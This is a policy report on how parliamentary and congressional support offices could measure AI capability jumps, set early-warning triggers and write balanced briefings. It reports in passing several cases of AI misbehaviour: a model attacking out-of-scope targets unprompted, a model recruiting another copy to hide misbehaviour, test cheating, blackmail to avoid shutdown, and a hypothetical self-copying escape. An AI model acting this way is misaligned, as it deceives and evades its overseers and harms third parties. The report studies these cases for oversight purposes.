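Legislators may find security tests easier to use than mathematics problems, because the tests measure an ability that can do harm. The UK AI Security Institute puts models on a simulated company network and asks them to carry out a multi-step attack, from breaking in to taking control. It records how far each model gets and how often it finishes. Earlier models stalled partway, but in 2026 the strongest began to complete the whole attack in some attempts.

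The partial results are useful for spotting a jump because a count of completed steps shows whether the models were getting closer to a complete attack before they first succeeded. A test that recorded only complete attacks would have shown no successes for years and then a sudden one.

The institute also estimates how long it takes for the length of cyber tasks that models can complete to double. It has shortened that estimate as new models arrived, and *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that the newest models were ahead of even the faster trend. An office has more reason to take this seriously than a single record score. But when a trend estimate needs repeated revision, a model that beats it may only show that the estimate was too low.

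A simulated network that nobody monitors for intruders is easier to attack than a well-defended one. The result also depends on how much computing time the testers allow, so if two models had different allowances, a difference in their results may not reflect a difference in capability.

Some security results reflect both a model's ability and its inclination to act. The institute found that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra attacked out-of-scope targets through their software suppliers in 29.2 percent of runs, against 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The attacks were fully simulated, and the testers had switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards. Nobody had asked the models to attack these targets. Astra may have been better at such attacks, more inclined to start them, or both. A committee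 would be interested in either change, but only greater ability would count as a rise in capability.

The AI Security Institute says it passes findings to AI companies and national security partners as part of its daily work, so these companies and partners may learn of a jump in capability well before Parliament does.

### What developers declare and disclose

Some companies decide in advance which abilities would require stronger safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two such levels, High and Critical. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cyber security, about seven months after it first treated a model as High. This classification is informative because OpenAI had to keep the model's full cyber abilities from most customers, which a firm is unlikely to do for publicity alone.

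A declared level can still overstate or hide a change in capability. If one model falls just short of the threshold and the next just passes it, the announcement looks like a jump even though the ability has hardly changed. A large rise that stays below the threshold produces no announcement at all. The company also writes the definition, runs most of the tests and decides whether the model has qualified.

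Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR read the review of Anthropic alongside the company's safety policy and thought Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. An office could cite this as Cotra's reading, but it shouldn't attribute it to Anthropic.

Companies also publish figures from their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks its agents completed alone rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. These figures address some of the complaints about artificial tests, because OpenAI's researchers actually needed the tasks done. But researchers may give agents different tasks as the models improve, as iXBT notes, so the March and October figures may not be directly comparable. The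 average also combines different kinds of work, with rates ranging from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing some kinds of code.

OpenAI argues in the same document that AI companies should be required to report such indicators. An office can describe this recommendation but not adopt it.

An incident can reveal a new capability without a benchmark. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, members learned that AI agents could get into a real company's systems, whatever they thought of simulated tests. But an incident enters the record only if someone notices and discloses it. A rise in reported incidents could mean that models have become more capable, that more people are using them, or that companies are watching more closely.

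A fall in observed misbehaviour could be a bad sign. OpenAI told METR about several incidents involving GPT-5.6 Sol, including attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught these incidents, but said it could become more worried if later models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. METR also disclosed that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information, though METR did not change its conclusions after OpenAI's review.

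### Choosing what to watch

An office with very little time could reasonably track just two of these measures, the Epoch index for the general pace of progress and the AI Security Institute's cyber tests for a skill that members may want to legislate on. They come from different bodies and have different weaknesses, so a rise in both is unlikely to be the result of one faulty test or one harness that gives models too much help. The time horizon is a useful third measure, mainly for its trend over a year or more, and incidents deserve attention whenever they happen.

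| Measure | Independence | Frequency | Room before saturation, late 2026 | Relevance to legislators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | Non-profit, but needs companies' consent to test unreleased models | Irregular, with no new model on the chart for nearly four months in summer 2026 | More since November, when METR added longer tasks | Medium: pace of progress, mostly in software |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Research organisation | After most major releases | Plenty, if Epoch keeps adding harder tests | Medium: overall pace, but can hide a single skill |
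| ARC-AGI-3 | Non-profit | After major releases | Some on the standard harness, almost none on the other | Low: skill at unfamiliar puzzles |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research organisation | After major releases, until September | None | Low: advanced mathematics |
| SWE-bench Verified | Companies often run it on their own models | Frequent | Little that is meaningful, because of faulty tests | Low: coding, no longer reliable |
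| AI Security Institute's cyber tests | Government body that works with the companies | Irregular | Some, and the institute can build harder networks | High: ability to attack computer systems |
| Declared safety thresholds | The company decides | Only when a model crosses a line | Little above the top level | High: the company's own view of danger |
| OpenAI's research figures | The company measures itself | September and November 2026 | Plenty | Medium: how far AI speeds up AI research |
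| Reported incidents | Depends on who discovers and discloses them | Unpredictable | No upper limit | High: real events, sometimes with real victims |

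## Turning a measurement into an early warning

No legislative support office appears to run a published early-warning system for AI capability. They currently write briefings when a subject comes up. The House of Lords Library, the upper house's counterpart to the Commons Library, has briefed members on the possibility of people losing control of AI. It noted how uncertain the risk is and quoted the head of MI5, the British security service, who had raised it as a potential future threat in October 2025. But the Library does not appear to have a rule requiring it to write another briefing if a model does surprisingly well on a test.

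An early-warning system needs an indicator and a trigger. The indicator is a measure that an office watches because its movement may show a jump in AI capability before most people feel the consequences. The trigger is a value or event, set in advance, that obliges the office to act, such as by issuing a briefing. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) concludes that nobody yet has real-time indicators of rapid capability gains, so an office would have to rely on slower public measures.

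### Precedents in American budget law

Congress has already set conditions for one of its own offices to send it a warning. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates what laws will cost. A provision still on GovInfo, the government's legal publishing site, required CBO to notify Congress "at any time" if CBO or the White House budget office forecast that the economy would shrink for two quarters in a row. CBO also had to notify Congress if the Commerce Department reported that growth had been below 1 percent in each of the two latest quarters.

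CBO's director sent the notice as a letter to the leaders of both chambers. The Senate majority leader then had to introduce a resolution to suspend some of the rules that limit spending and tax cuts, so that Congress could respond quickly to a recession. In the CRS report *Suspension of Budget Enforcement Procedures During Low Economic Growth*, Keith (2008) counts five notices between 1991 and 2002. The Senate rejected all five resolutions, one by 99 votes to 1.

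The suspension procedure expired in 2006, after Congress had declined to act on five warnings. In April 2008 the Commerce Department announced two quarters of 0.6 percent growth, which would have met the second condition. Congress had already passed a stimulus act without a warning, and the president had signed it eleven weeks before the announcement. In 2011 Congress exempted CBO from the duty to notify, as Budget Counsel's *Budget Control Act of 2011* shows.

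CBO's part of the procedure worked. It had to report a fact, using numbers that Congress had chosen, and did not need to say whether to suspend the rules. Senators then voted knowing that growth was low. According to Budget Counsel (2017), the chairman of the Senate Budget Committee compared the procedure to a circuit breaker, but it only made the Senate vote on whether to suspend the rules and did not suspend them automatically.

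Medicare, the federal health programme for older Americans, has a funding warning that is supposed to lead to legislation. Its trustees check whether, within seven years, the gap between the programme's spending and its dedicated income will exceed 45 percent of spending. McDermott+'s *Medicare trustees release annual report on Medicare's financial status* explains that two such findings in a row trigger the warning. The president must then propose legislation, and Congress must consider it on a faster timetable. The trustees have now issued the warning nine years in a row, but no president has sent a proposal in more than a decade, according to AARP (2026), an organisation for older Americans.

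The Medicare warning goes off every year because spending has already passed the level that triggers it, so members learn nothing new from it. An AI trigger of "any model with a time horizon over eight hours" would soon have the same problem, since nearly every leading model would set it off. A trigger based on departures from the trend would stay informative for longer, because the expected value rises as models improve.

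### Published proposals for AI

Most proposals for AI early warning are meant for governments, not legislatures. In *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee (2024) proposed a clearinghouse for reports of AI capabilities that people could use for harm as well as good. Congress would fund the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that handles export controls, to receive the reports, sort them and pass them on. Because the aim is to give defenders as much time as possible before news of a capability reaches the public, an office that publishes its briefings would probably be among the last to hear.

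Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, builds on that proposal and borrows from banking. Since the 2008 crisis, bank regulators have watched the gap between a country's lending and its usual share of the economy. When the gap widens, they have to consider making banks hold more capital. Mehta proposes a similar Capability Surge Index for AI, based mainly on how fast a measure of risk is rising across the leading companies. For each model, that measure multiplies three numbers:

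risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach each run from 0 to 1. Reach is the share of other systems and users that the model could affect. Two quicker signals supplement the index: trends on standard benchmarks, and tests in which a model crosses a danger threshold set in advance.

Under Mehta's scheme, the regulator would have to respond publicly to a rise in the index, but the rules would not tighten automatically. The regulator could decide to do nothing, as long as it gave reasons. This is the proposal closest to what a legislative support office could do, because it requires an explanation without dictating a policy.

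The index can miss jumps, however. Mehta scores autonomy relative to the most autonomous system so far, so every new record holder gets a 1, even if it is twice as autonomous as the last. Reach is scored the same way. At the frontier, the main index would therefore respond mostly to compute, and the regulator would have to rely on the benchmark trends to notice a model that did much more with the same compute. Mehta reports no experiments and acknowledges that the scheme could give false assurance by looking more rigorous than it is.

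*Warning lights on AI are blinking again*, an opinion article in the Oman Observer, calls for a weekly council of AI companies' technical leaders and senior American security officials, as part of a system that "forces decisions before the picture is complete". That may be a good idea for a government, but an office that serves every party can't force decisions on legislators.

Insiders also worry about the lack of warning. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the American government to build the capacity to "pace" the automation of AI research, according to IFP, a think tank. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which summarises IFP's report, argues that such automation could speed up AI progress with little warning.

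### An illustrative design: the question and the measure

The following design illustrates how an office such as POST or CRS could build a warning from public measurements. No office has adopted it.

The office should first write down a question that measurements can answer yes or no, such as "Can AI models now complete much longer tasks alone than the earlier trend led us to expect?" A question like "Is AI becoming dangerous?" is a poor choice because no test can answer it. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments should be ready to restrain AI, yet it accepts that it is hard to translate benchmark results into a level of risk and harder still to set clear red lines.

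*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) proposes that public institutions monitor capabilities to detect when new kinds of harm, dependency or delegation become plausible. An office can use this proposal to judge which capabilities members are likely to care about. But the trigger for a warning should not depend on whether harm is plausible, because people could disagree about whether the trigger had been met.

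METR's 50 percent time horizon is the natural measure for the question about longer tasks. The office must also decide which version of the test to use and how to count cheating. An office that chose its scoring rule after seeing METR's three results for GPT-5.6 Sol could have picked the rule that produced the warning it wanted.

A support office could get more warning by monitoring the skills a model needs before it can do something dangerous. Apollo Research recommends mapping these precursors for scheming, in which an AI system hides its real aims from the people overseeing it. But a model can acquire a few of these skills without ever gaining the dangerous ability, so warnings based on them will often be premature.

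The most direct signs of faster AI progress are inside AI companies. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests tracking the number and length of experiments that AI agents run, the share of code they write, their error rates and the kinds of research problems staff give them. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the industry's Frontier Model Forum, also discusses leading indicators that could warn companies of emerging capabilities. But companies can stop publishing these numbers at any time, so an office can't base a trigger on them.

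### The baseline

To call a result surprising, the office needs a prediction to compare it with. If the time horizon doubles at a steady rate, the formula is:

H(t) = H0 × 2^((t − t0)/D)

H0 is the horizon on the starting date t0, D is the doubling time, and H(t) is the predicted horizon on a later date t. The size of the surprise, measured in doublings, is:

surprise = log2(observed/predicted)

A result exactly on trend has a surprise of 0. A horizon twice as long as predicted has a surprise of 1, and a horizon half as long as predicted has a surprise of −1.

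METR measured a horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released on 24 November 2025. It measured 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, released 73 days later on 5 February 2026. With a doubling time of 131 days, the predicted horizon for Opus 4.6 is 320 × 2^(73/131), or about 471 minutes.

| Period METR used | Doubling time | Predicted horizon | Observed horizon | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
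| Since 2023 | 131 days | About 471 minutes | 719 minutes | 0.61 doublings |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | About 566 minutes | 719 minutes | 0.35 doublings |

The same model looks nearly twice as surprising against the slower trend. Noahpinion still gives a doubling time of seven months for software development. That trend would have predicted only about 406 minutes, making the surprise more than 0.8. An analyst who wanted an alarm could therefore get one by choosing an old trend. METR published both doubling times in the table a week before Anthropic released Opus 4.6, so an office could have committed to one beforehand.

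Neither surprise proves that capability jumped. The 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, so METR's data could not rule out that Opus 4.5 already had a horizon of 719 minutes. The interval for Opus 4.6 began at about five hours, which is below the central estimate for Opus 4.5.

METR also corrected its modelling mistake in March 2026, after it had published the figure of 320 minutes, and the figure of 719 takes the correction into account. The true surprise could therefore be larger or smaller than the calculated one. If the correction took 10 percent off the older model's horizon, for example, the surprise would rise by about 0.15. To find out, the analyst would need both models' horizons from the same version of the method.

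By a rough calculation, the new model would need more than four times its predicted horizon to stand out clearly. The interval for Opus 4.5 spans about 2.1 doublings from bottom to top, and the one for Opus 4.6 about 3.7. If the errors are independent, the square root of the sum of the squared half-spans gives a margin of about 2.1 doublings either way. The real margin is probably smaller, because METR gave both models many of the same tasks and some errors would cancel out, but 0.61 doublings is still far from convincing.

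The office could reduce the problem by starting its baseline from a line fitted to many models, so that one odd measurement doesn't distort every later prediction. It could also wait to issue a warning until several new models from different companies were above the line, which would make the warning more reliable but delay it.

### The trigger

An office might promise to brief a committee whenever a measurement exceeds its forecast by more than one doubling. A lower threshold would catch more real jumps but also more flukes, which can easily outnumber real jumps because those are rare.

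Suppose that 5 percent of new releases are real capability jumps, and that the indicator flags 80 percent of those jumps but also 10 percent of ordinary releases. Out of 1,000 releases, it would flag 40 of the 50 jumps and 95 of the 950 ordinary releases. Only 40 of the 135 flagged releases, or about 30 percent, would be real jumps, even though the indicator sounds quite accurate.

If the office looked at 40 releases a year, it would raise five or six alarms, and one or two of them would be real. Members might accept that if each alarm meant reading a single page, but they would tolerate far fewer false alarms if each one led to a committee hearing.

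The trigger also has to leave time for a response. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes a large gap between the capabilities that developers must report and those that would make them pause. Passing a law can take a year or more, so an office has a similar reason to set its trigger well below any level at which members are likely to consider legislating.

Some other triggers are simpler to apply but measure the wrong thing. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, reversed in January 2025, made companies report on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* points out that the order never required companies to run particular tests or report particular capabilities, so a company could exceed the threshold without telling anyone what its model could do.

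An office could instead wait for a company to announce that a model has crossed one of the company's own safety thresholds. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) argues that notifying regulators of such crossings gives them time to prepare. These announcements are worth watching, but the company can rewrite its safety policy. Mehta notes that Anthropic's 2026 rewrite replaced earlier commitments to pause with safety roadmaps and risk reports. A trigger tied to the old commitments would have stopped working without any decision by Parliament.

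### The second source

A second indicator can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose it is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent. The chance that both go off for an ordinary release is 10 percent of 10 percent, or 1 percent. The chance that both catch a real jump is 80 percent of 80 percent, or 64 percent.

| When the office sounds the alarm | Jumps caught, out of 50 | False alarms, out of 950 ordinary releases | Share of alarms that are real |
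|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator goes off | 40 | 95 | About 30 percent |
| Both indicators go off | 32 | About 10 | About 77 percent |
| At least one of two goes off | 48 | About 180 | About 21 percent |

Requiring both makes an alarm much more credible, but the office would then miss 36 percent of jumps, or about one every 17 months at 40 releases a year. Members who fear a missed jump more than a wasted briefing might reasonably prefer the last row.

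The calculation also depends heavily on the two indicators being independent, and independent indicators are hard to find in AI testing. A model that is good at tests and little else could set off both. A second indicator that always repeated the first would add no information. Suppose the second indicator gives a false alarm half the time when the first one does, instead of a tenth of the time. False alarms then rise from about 10 to about 48, and the share of alarms that are real falls from 77 to 40 percent.

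The office should therefore choose a second source with different tasks and different staff. The AI Security Institute's cyber tests would be a better check on METR's time horizon than another set of software problems. But a model might get much better at long tasks without getting better at hacking, in which case the cyber tests would fail to confirm a real jump. The Epoch index covers more skills but overlaps more with the tests that companies train for.

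Second sources can also be slow, as METR's long gap in the summer of 2026 showed. The office could set a limit of, say, four weeks, and then brief members anyway and tell them that nobody had confirmed the result. While waiting, it could check simple things, such as whether the testers had changed their method or the company had used a special harness. METR's template safety policy for developers also starts with simple preliminary tests.

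### The response

The alarm should commit the office to a specific task and a deadline, such as a short briefing to the relevant committee within ten working days. The briefing would include the prediction, the result, the margin of error and whether a second source agreed. If a later correction brought the result back in line with the prediction, the office would tell everyone who had received the briefing. A public log of alarms, including the false ones, would let members judge after a few years whether the system was worth having.

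An office can prepare much of the useful material early because it doesn't depend on the alarm. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) argues that governments should test what they could do in many possible futures instead of planning only for the most likely one. Its example is an unreleased frontier model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers. If that happened today, who would detect it, which agency would be responsible, and what legal powers would that agency need to stop the model?

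An office can answer most of these questions by reading statutes and calling agencies. It might find that two agencies each think the other is responsible. The office could report this without recommending which agency should take charge, and members could act on it whether or not a model ever escapes.

### Whether a trigger is a form of advice

The trigger "If the surprise exceeds one doubling, the office will brief the committee within ten working days" places a duty only on the office, and members can read the briefing and do nothing. The trigger "If the surprise exceeds one doubling, Parliament should require companies to pause" uses the same number, but it is a policy recommendation that takes effect once the threshold is crossed.

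The office would also have to word the alarm carefully. It could report a comparison, such as "Progress was faster than the published trend predicted." A headline like "Urgent warning: AI progress is out of control" would push members toward a response even if the office never mentioned a bill.

A sceptical member could still object that the office made a political choice by setting the trigger at one doubling. This objection is largely right, as the false-alarm arithmetic shows. Let p be the chance that an alarm is real, M the harm from missing a jump, and F the harm from a false alarm. Sounding the alarm is worthwhile when p × M > (1 − p) × F, or equivalently when p > F/(F + M).

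A member who thinks a missed jump is ten times as bad as a false alarm would want to hear about any alarm with more than a 1 in 11 chance of being real. The single indicator is good enough for her, since 30 percent of its alarms are real. A member who thinks the two mistakes are equally bad would want at least an even chance, so he would insist on both indicators. They could agree on every measurement and still want different triggers, and further research by the office would not settle that disagreement.

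Choosing what to watch also involves values. An office that watches only for faster progress in hacking will send members only bad news about AI. It could partly correct this by also briefing them when progress is much slower than predicted, or by also watching a beneficial skill such as finding new medicines.

A trigger that fires when a result is either above or below the trend would need just as much checking. Under METR's usual scoring, GPT-5.6 Sol scored less than half of what a trend that doubles every four months would predict. An office that acted on that result alone would have told members that progress was stalling, even though the score was low largely because METR had counted the model's cheating as failure.

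The office can answer the sceptical member by publishing its trigger in advance. Staff then can't move the trigger after seeing which model has crossed it, and anyone can check whether they followed their own rule. Where to set the trigger is still a matter of values. Publishing it may also invite gaming, since Mehta warns that fixed thresholds encourage companies to plan around them. But companies have much less reason to game the office's trigger than a regulator's, because crossing the office's leads only to a briefing.

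The office could also show several triggers side by side. In the Opus example, the result would have set off a trigger of half a doubling against the slower trend but not the faster one, and a trigger of one doubling against neither. Members could then see how much the alarm depended on the choice of trigger and trend. The office would still need one trigger that obliged it to write, because otherwise it could decide each time whether the subject was worth reporting.

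The most direct answer is to let a committee set the trigger. Congress did this for CBO when it wrote the 1 percent growth figure into law, and nobody could fairly accuse CBO's director of alarmism for sending the letter it triggers. Members would then decide how to weigh missed jumps against false alarms, which is the kind of decision voters elect them to make. The office would stay in charge of the measurements, so no committee could ask it to leave out an inconvenient result.

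A committee's majority could misuse the trigger by setting it so high that nothing reached it, or so low that every release did. A trigger in statute may also outlast its usefulness, as Medicare's has. The office could show how often each proposed setting would have produced a warning over the past three years, and which of those warnings were supported by later evidence. It would be comparing options, as CRS already does with bills. The committee could review the setting in public once a year, and the minority could object on the record if it thought the majority was trying to suppress warnings.

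Whoever sets the trigger, the office should brief members when it is met and should also brief them on serious events that don't meet it. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, members had good reason to want a briefing, whatever the time-horizon chart showed that week. An office that stayed silent because no measurement had reached the trigger would have failed its readers.

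## Writing and revising a briefing on frontier AI

An office's staff must fit the evidence into a briefing of a few pages that people in every party will trust. An author can unintentionally give advice without writing "should", for example by presenting a company's claim as fact or by choosing which questions to leave the reader with. A briefing on frontier AI also starts to go out of date as soon as the office releases it.

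### From request to release

When the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) chooses a subject for a briefing, it considers how much time its authors have, what is coming up in Parliament, what members are asking about, and what is new in research and policy. The House of Commons Library considers similar things, but looks at new data releases and international events instead of new research. A paper showing that AI models can do something new is therefore a more natural starting point for a POST briefing than for a Library one.

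The Library also aims to brief members on every major government bill before its second reading, the first full debate on the bill. The government has not introduced an AI bill, so briefings on frontier AI have to be prompted by other debates, members' questions or the authors' own judgement. The Library's briefing for a debate on AI safety is dated 9 December 2025, the day before the debate.

The House of Lords Library wrote its briefing on people losing control of AI because a Conservative peer, Lord Fairfax, had tabled a question for a short debate on 8 January 2026. The briefing cites a government report published on 18 December and a campaign's web page accessed on 22 December. A POST author would find it much harder to use such recent evidence, because the first draft is due five weeks before publication.

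A POST author typically learns more from the next steps, reading the research and interviewing people. Someone who works with a benchmark can tell her that people in the field no longer trust it, perhaps a year before this appears in a journal. She then writes a draft, which colleagues and outside experts review.

Anyone can read the briefing after release, and POST and the Library both promise to correct factual errors that readers point out. Publishing helps because thousands of readers will notice errors that four reviewers missed.

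The main formats differ in how they end and in what happens to them afterwards.

| Format | What it does | How it ends | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRS In Focus | Explains one issue for Congress, usually in two pages | Often with possible actions and questions | CRS revises some of them and keeps the old versions online |
| GAO Science & Tech Spotlight | Explains one technology under fixed headings | With policy questions | GAO notes no revision on the one about AI agents |
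| POSTnote | Reviews the research on one subject | Sometimes with policy considerations | POST does not normally revise it |
| Commons Library briefing | Covers a bill, a debate or an area of policy | Often with further reading | The Library often revises it |
| Confidential reply | Answers one member's question | However the question requires | Only the member's office sees it |

A confidential reply can start from the member's goal, so if she asks how her bill could make AI companies report break-ins, the analyst doesn't have to discuss whether companies should have to report them. But outsiders can't check whether the reply was fair or its dates were correct. CRS produced about 75 custom responses for every new report in fiscal 2024, so its public documents are a small part of what its analysts tell Congress.

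### A CRS briefing on a company's fight with the government

*Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026), an In Focus from the Congressional Research Service, describes a live dispute between an AI company and the president. Anthropic had asked for two exceptions in a defence contract, so that its Claude models would not run fully autonomous weapons or help with mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the defence secretary announced that he was having the company designated a supply-chain risk. In June, the Commerce Department barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and lifted the restriction 18 days later.

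CRS makes clear whose claims it is reporting. In the 14 October version, Anthropic "claimed" that it had requested the exceptions and "stated" that today's models are not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. CRS uses "per Anthropic" when it reports that the company limited an earlier model, Mythos Preview, to about 50 partners because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. It also puts quotation marks around the company's description of Fable 5 as "made safe for general use", so that readers don't mistake it for CRS's own assessment. It marks news reports with "reportedly", which it uses six times.

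The hedging is a little uneven. CRS writes in the opening paragraph that the Commerce Department "reportedly" imposed export controls, but later states without qualification that the department required Anthropic to restrict access. This leaves it unclear whether CRS had confirmed the action.

A bigger problem is that a carefully attributed document can still be unbalanced. CRS quotes Anthropic's reasons for both exceptions, including its warning that autonomous weapons running on current models would endanger soldiers and civilians, but it doesn't give the Pentagon's reason for refusing the exceptions. The department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, and CRS could have explained that in half a sentence. CRS has a separate short briefing on the military side, *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon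 Systems* (2026), but a member who reads only the In Focus gets just Anthropic's argument.

CRS presents two contrasting views of how the government's actions affect Anthropic. It first suggests that they might not hurt the company much. Anthropic had a defence contract worth up to $200 million and a State Department award of $18,960, while its revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year. Even if the Pentagon had paid the full $200 million in one year, the contract would have made up less than half of 1 percent of that revenue. CRS then reports Anthropic's statement that the government is "harming Anthropic irreparably". Both could be true, since the company also sells to defence contractors, some of which stopped using Claude. CRS explains that the effect depends largely on how such clients respond.

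The next pair is weaker. If Anthropic lost so much revenue that it couldn't develop new models, other companies would have fewer to build on. On the other hand, Claude became the most popular free app on Apple's American chart the day after the president's order. The first point matters far more, because a good day on a chart of free apps does little to replace a leading developer, and free downloads don't directly bring in money. CRS is neutral in the strict sense, since it sets the two side by side without comment. An objective analyst could have added a sentence on how much the second offsets the first without taking a position on the dispute.

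CRS uses the phrase "Congress may" to present actions only as possibilities. It says Congress may hold hearings on the Pentagon's authority to make such designations, or consider laws on sensitive uses of AI and on how to regulate it. "Alternatively", Congress may wait for the two sides to reach an agreement or for further legal action. Waiting is easy to forget because it isn't a bill, but leaving it out would suggest that Congress ought to act.

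The briefing ends with five questions and no conclusion. In one, CRS asks how difficult and costly it is for an agency to switch AI models. That question would be useful to almost any member on either side of the dispute.

### GAO's briefing on AI agents

GAO builds its technology summaries from a template. Its *Science & Tech Spotlight* on AI agents, published on 10 September 2025, begins with why the subject matters and three key takeaways. Next, it explains what agents are, how they work and how mature they are. It describes them as collecting data, evaluating it and acting on it, much as a self-driving car scans the road, plans a path and steers. The Spotlight then lists opportunities and challenges, followed by "Policy Context and Questions".

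With fixed headings, even an author who is enthusiastic about a technology has to fill in the challenges. GAO lists three opportunities, including drones that track wildfires, and four challenges, including misuse by hackers. Readers can also compare one technology with another. But the template suits some technologies better than others. The question "How mature is it?" makes sense for a new kind of battery but is harder to answer for AI agents, which may be excellent at one task and very poor at the next, and whose performance on both can change before the next budget.

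GAO closes with three sensible questions and makes no recommendation. It asks how to evaluate agents before using them, what monitoring and oversight "could be established", and what agents will mean for the workforce, "including any potential job loss".

### Whether questions steer the reader

Questions can still push a member toward an answer. All three of GAO's questions correspond to challenges it lists, and none to an opportunity. A busy reader who skips to the end would come away thinking mainly about evaluation, oversight and unemployment. GAO could have asked what prevents federal agencies from using agents to fight wildfires, which a member worried about too little use of AI would want to know.

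One of the CRS questions is how government actions "in response to a company's efforts to maintain safety measures" might affect work on AI safety. That wording follows Anthropic's account of the dispute. The administration could describe the same actions as a response to a supplier that wanted to limit how the military used its product. A fairer version would be "How might the government's actions affect companies' work on AI safety?"

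The other CRS questions are worded fairly, but the set is unbalanced. They cover companies' revenue and incentives, future agreements and the cost of switching. None covers how a supplier's limits might affect military operations, which is presumably the main concern of the designation's supporters. The omission is partly a matter of scope, since the briefing's title presents it as being about innovation and competition.

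An author can test a draft by giving only the questions to two colleagues and asking one to argue for the government and the other for the company. If either colleague finds no useful question on the list, the author should add one. The test takes ten minutes and would probably have caught both problems.

The choice of outside views can steer readers in the same way. In its briefing on loss of control, the Lords Library summarises proposals from the Ada Lovelace Institute, ControlAI, RAND and the Center for AI Safety. All four want more safeguards, and ControlAI wants a ban on developing superintelligent AI, meaning AI that could outperform people at every mental task. The Library attributes every proposal correctly and endorses none. But nobody in that section argues that new rules would be premature or would do more harm than good. The sceptics appear only in one footnote, which cites their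 *Economist* article. A peer could fairly conclude that informed people agree on the need for action and differ only on the details.

### How a number gets old

GAO's spotlight also contains a figure that is hard to check. Under "How mature is it?", GAO reports that in one study the best agent could complete only about 30 percent of software development tasks by itself, but GAO doesn't name the study. The only outside work it lists is an October 2024 paper from a research centre at Georgetown University, and it doesn't connect the figure to that paper.

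One possible source is TheAgentCompany, an academic benchmark that tests agents in a simulated software firm, where the best agent finished about 30 percent of the tasks. But many of those tasks are in areas like human resources and finance. If GAO meant this study, "software development tasks" is the wrong description. A member would have to call GAO to confirm the source.

GAO's figure of "about 30 percent" is almost impossible to update without knowing which test it came from and the kind and length of the tasks. An agent that completes 30 percent of month-long projects would be far more capable than one that completes 30 percent of ten-minute jobs. On METR's tests, the time horizon of the best models roughly tripled between August 2025 and February 2026, and by October OpenAI reported that its agents completed nearly half of its two-to-four-hour research tasks alone. These results don't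 show what the best agent would now score on GAO's unnamed test, but they do show that nobody should quote "about 30 percent" as a description of agents in late 2026.

In about ten more words, GAO could have given the study's name, its date and the typical length of a task, which would have let readers look up the latest score on the same test.

GAO is similarly brief about an alarming result, mentioning that in one test AI agents "tried to blackmail humans to avoid being shut down". The Lords Library describes what appears to be the same research, but it cites the source in a footnote and explains that the researchers were stress-testing models in a hypothetical company, so members know that no real person was threatened.

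### Six months of revisions

CRS revised its In Focus *Federal Government and Anthropic* several times in 2026, so readers can compare the versions to see what an office changes and what it leaves alone. The first version is from 5 May.

| Part of the briefing | 5 May 2026 | 14 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Heading on the technology | "Potential Capabilities and Limitations" | "Capabilities and Limitations" |
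| Date given for the AI Security Institute's report | December 2024 (a mistake) | December 2025 |
| Stanford's 2025 AI Index | Cited | Gone |
| Latest revenue figure for Anthropic | $30 billion a year, from April | $47 billion a year, from May |
| What Congress might wait for | Rulings from the courts | An agreement or more legal action |
| Closing questions | Six | Five |

CRS kept up well with the law. In May it suggested that Congress might wait for the courts, and MeriTalk's account of the 31 July version shows that CRS still offered this as the alternative to acting, without giving advice. Then a judge in California struck down one of the Pentagon's two designations on 27 August, and an appeals court in Washington upheld the other on 25 September. By October, waiting for those courts no longer made much sense, so CRS suggested that Congress might wait for something else.

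CRS also improved the questions. In May, one quoted Anthropic's stated goal of "building reliably safe systems" and then asked how restricting its models might affect the reliability of government services. That would be hard to answer without first accepting the company's view of itself, and CRS had removed the question by October. It had also replaced a reference to a global "AI race" with "international competition", which is less likely to make members feel that they must hurry.

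The evidence on capability changed much less. In both versions, CRS writes that frontier models "demonstrate powerful capabilities, as measured by publicly available benchmarks and assessments", without naming a benchmark. It then quotes the AI Security Institute's finding, in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, of "vulnerabilities in every system [it] tested". The wrong date in May made this evidence look about 17 months old when it was five months old. CRS had corrected the date by July, but by October the evidence was ten months old.

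The institute's report, based on more than 30 systems, came out before Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The October briefing is largely about these newer models, but CRS's only independent test evidence covers older ones. CRS relies on Anthropic for information about what Mythos Preview can do.

Newer evidence was available from the same institute, which evaluated Mythos Preview in April. POST quotes the result in a briefing on cyber security, discussed below. CRS could have added the result in one sentence, so that members could compare the company's claim with a government body's finding.

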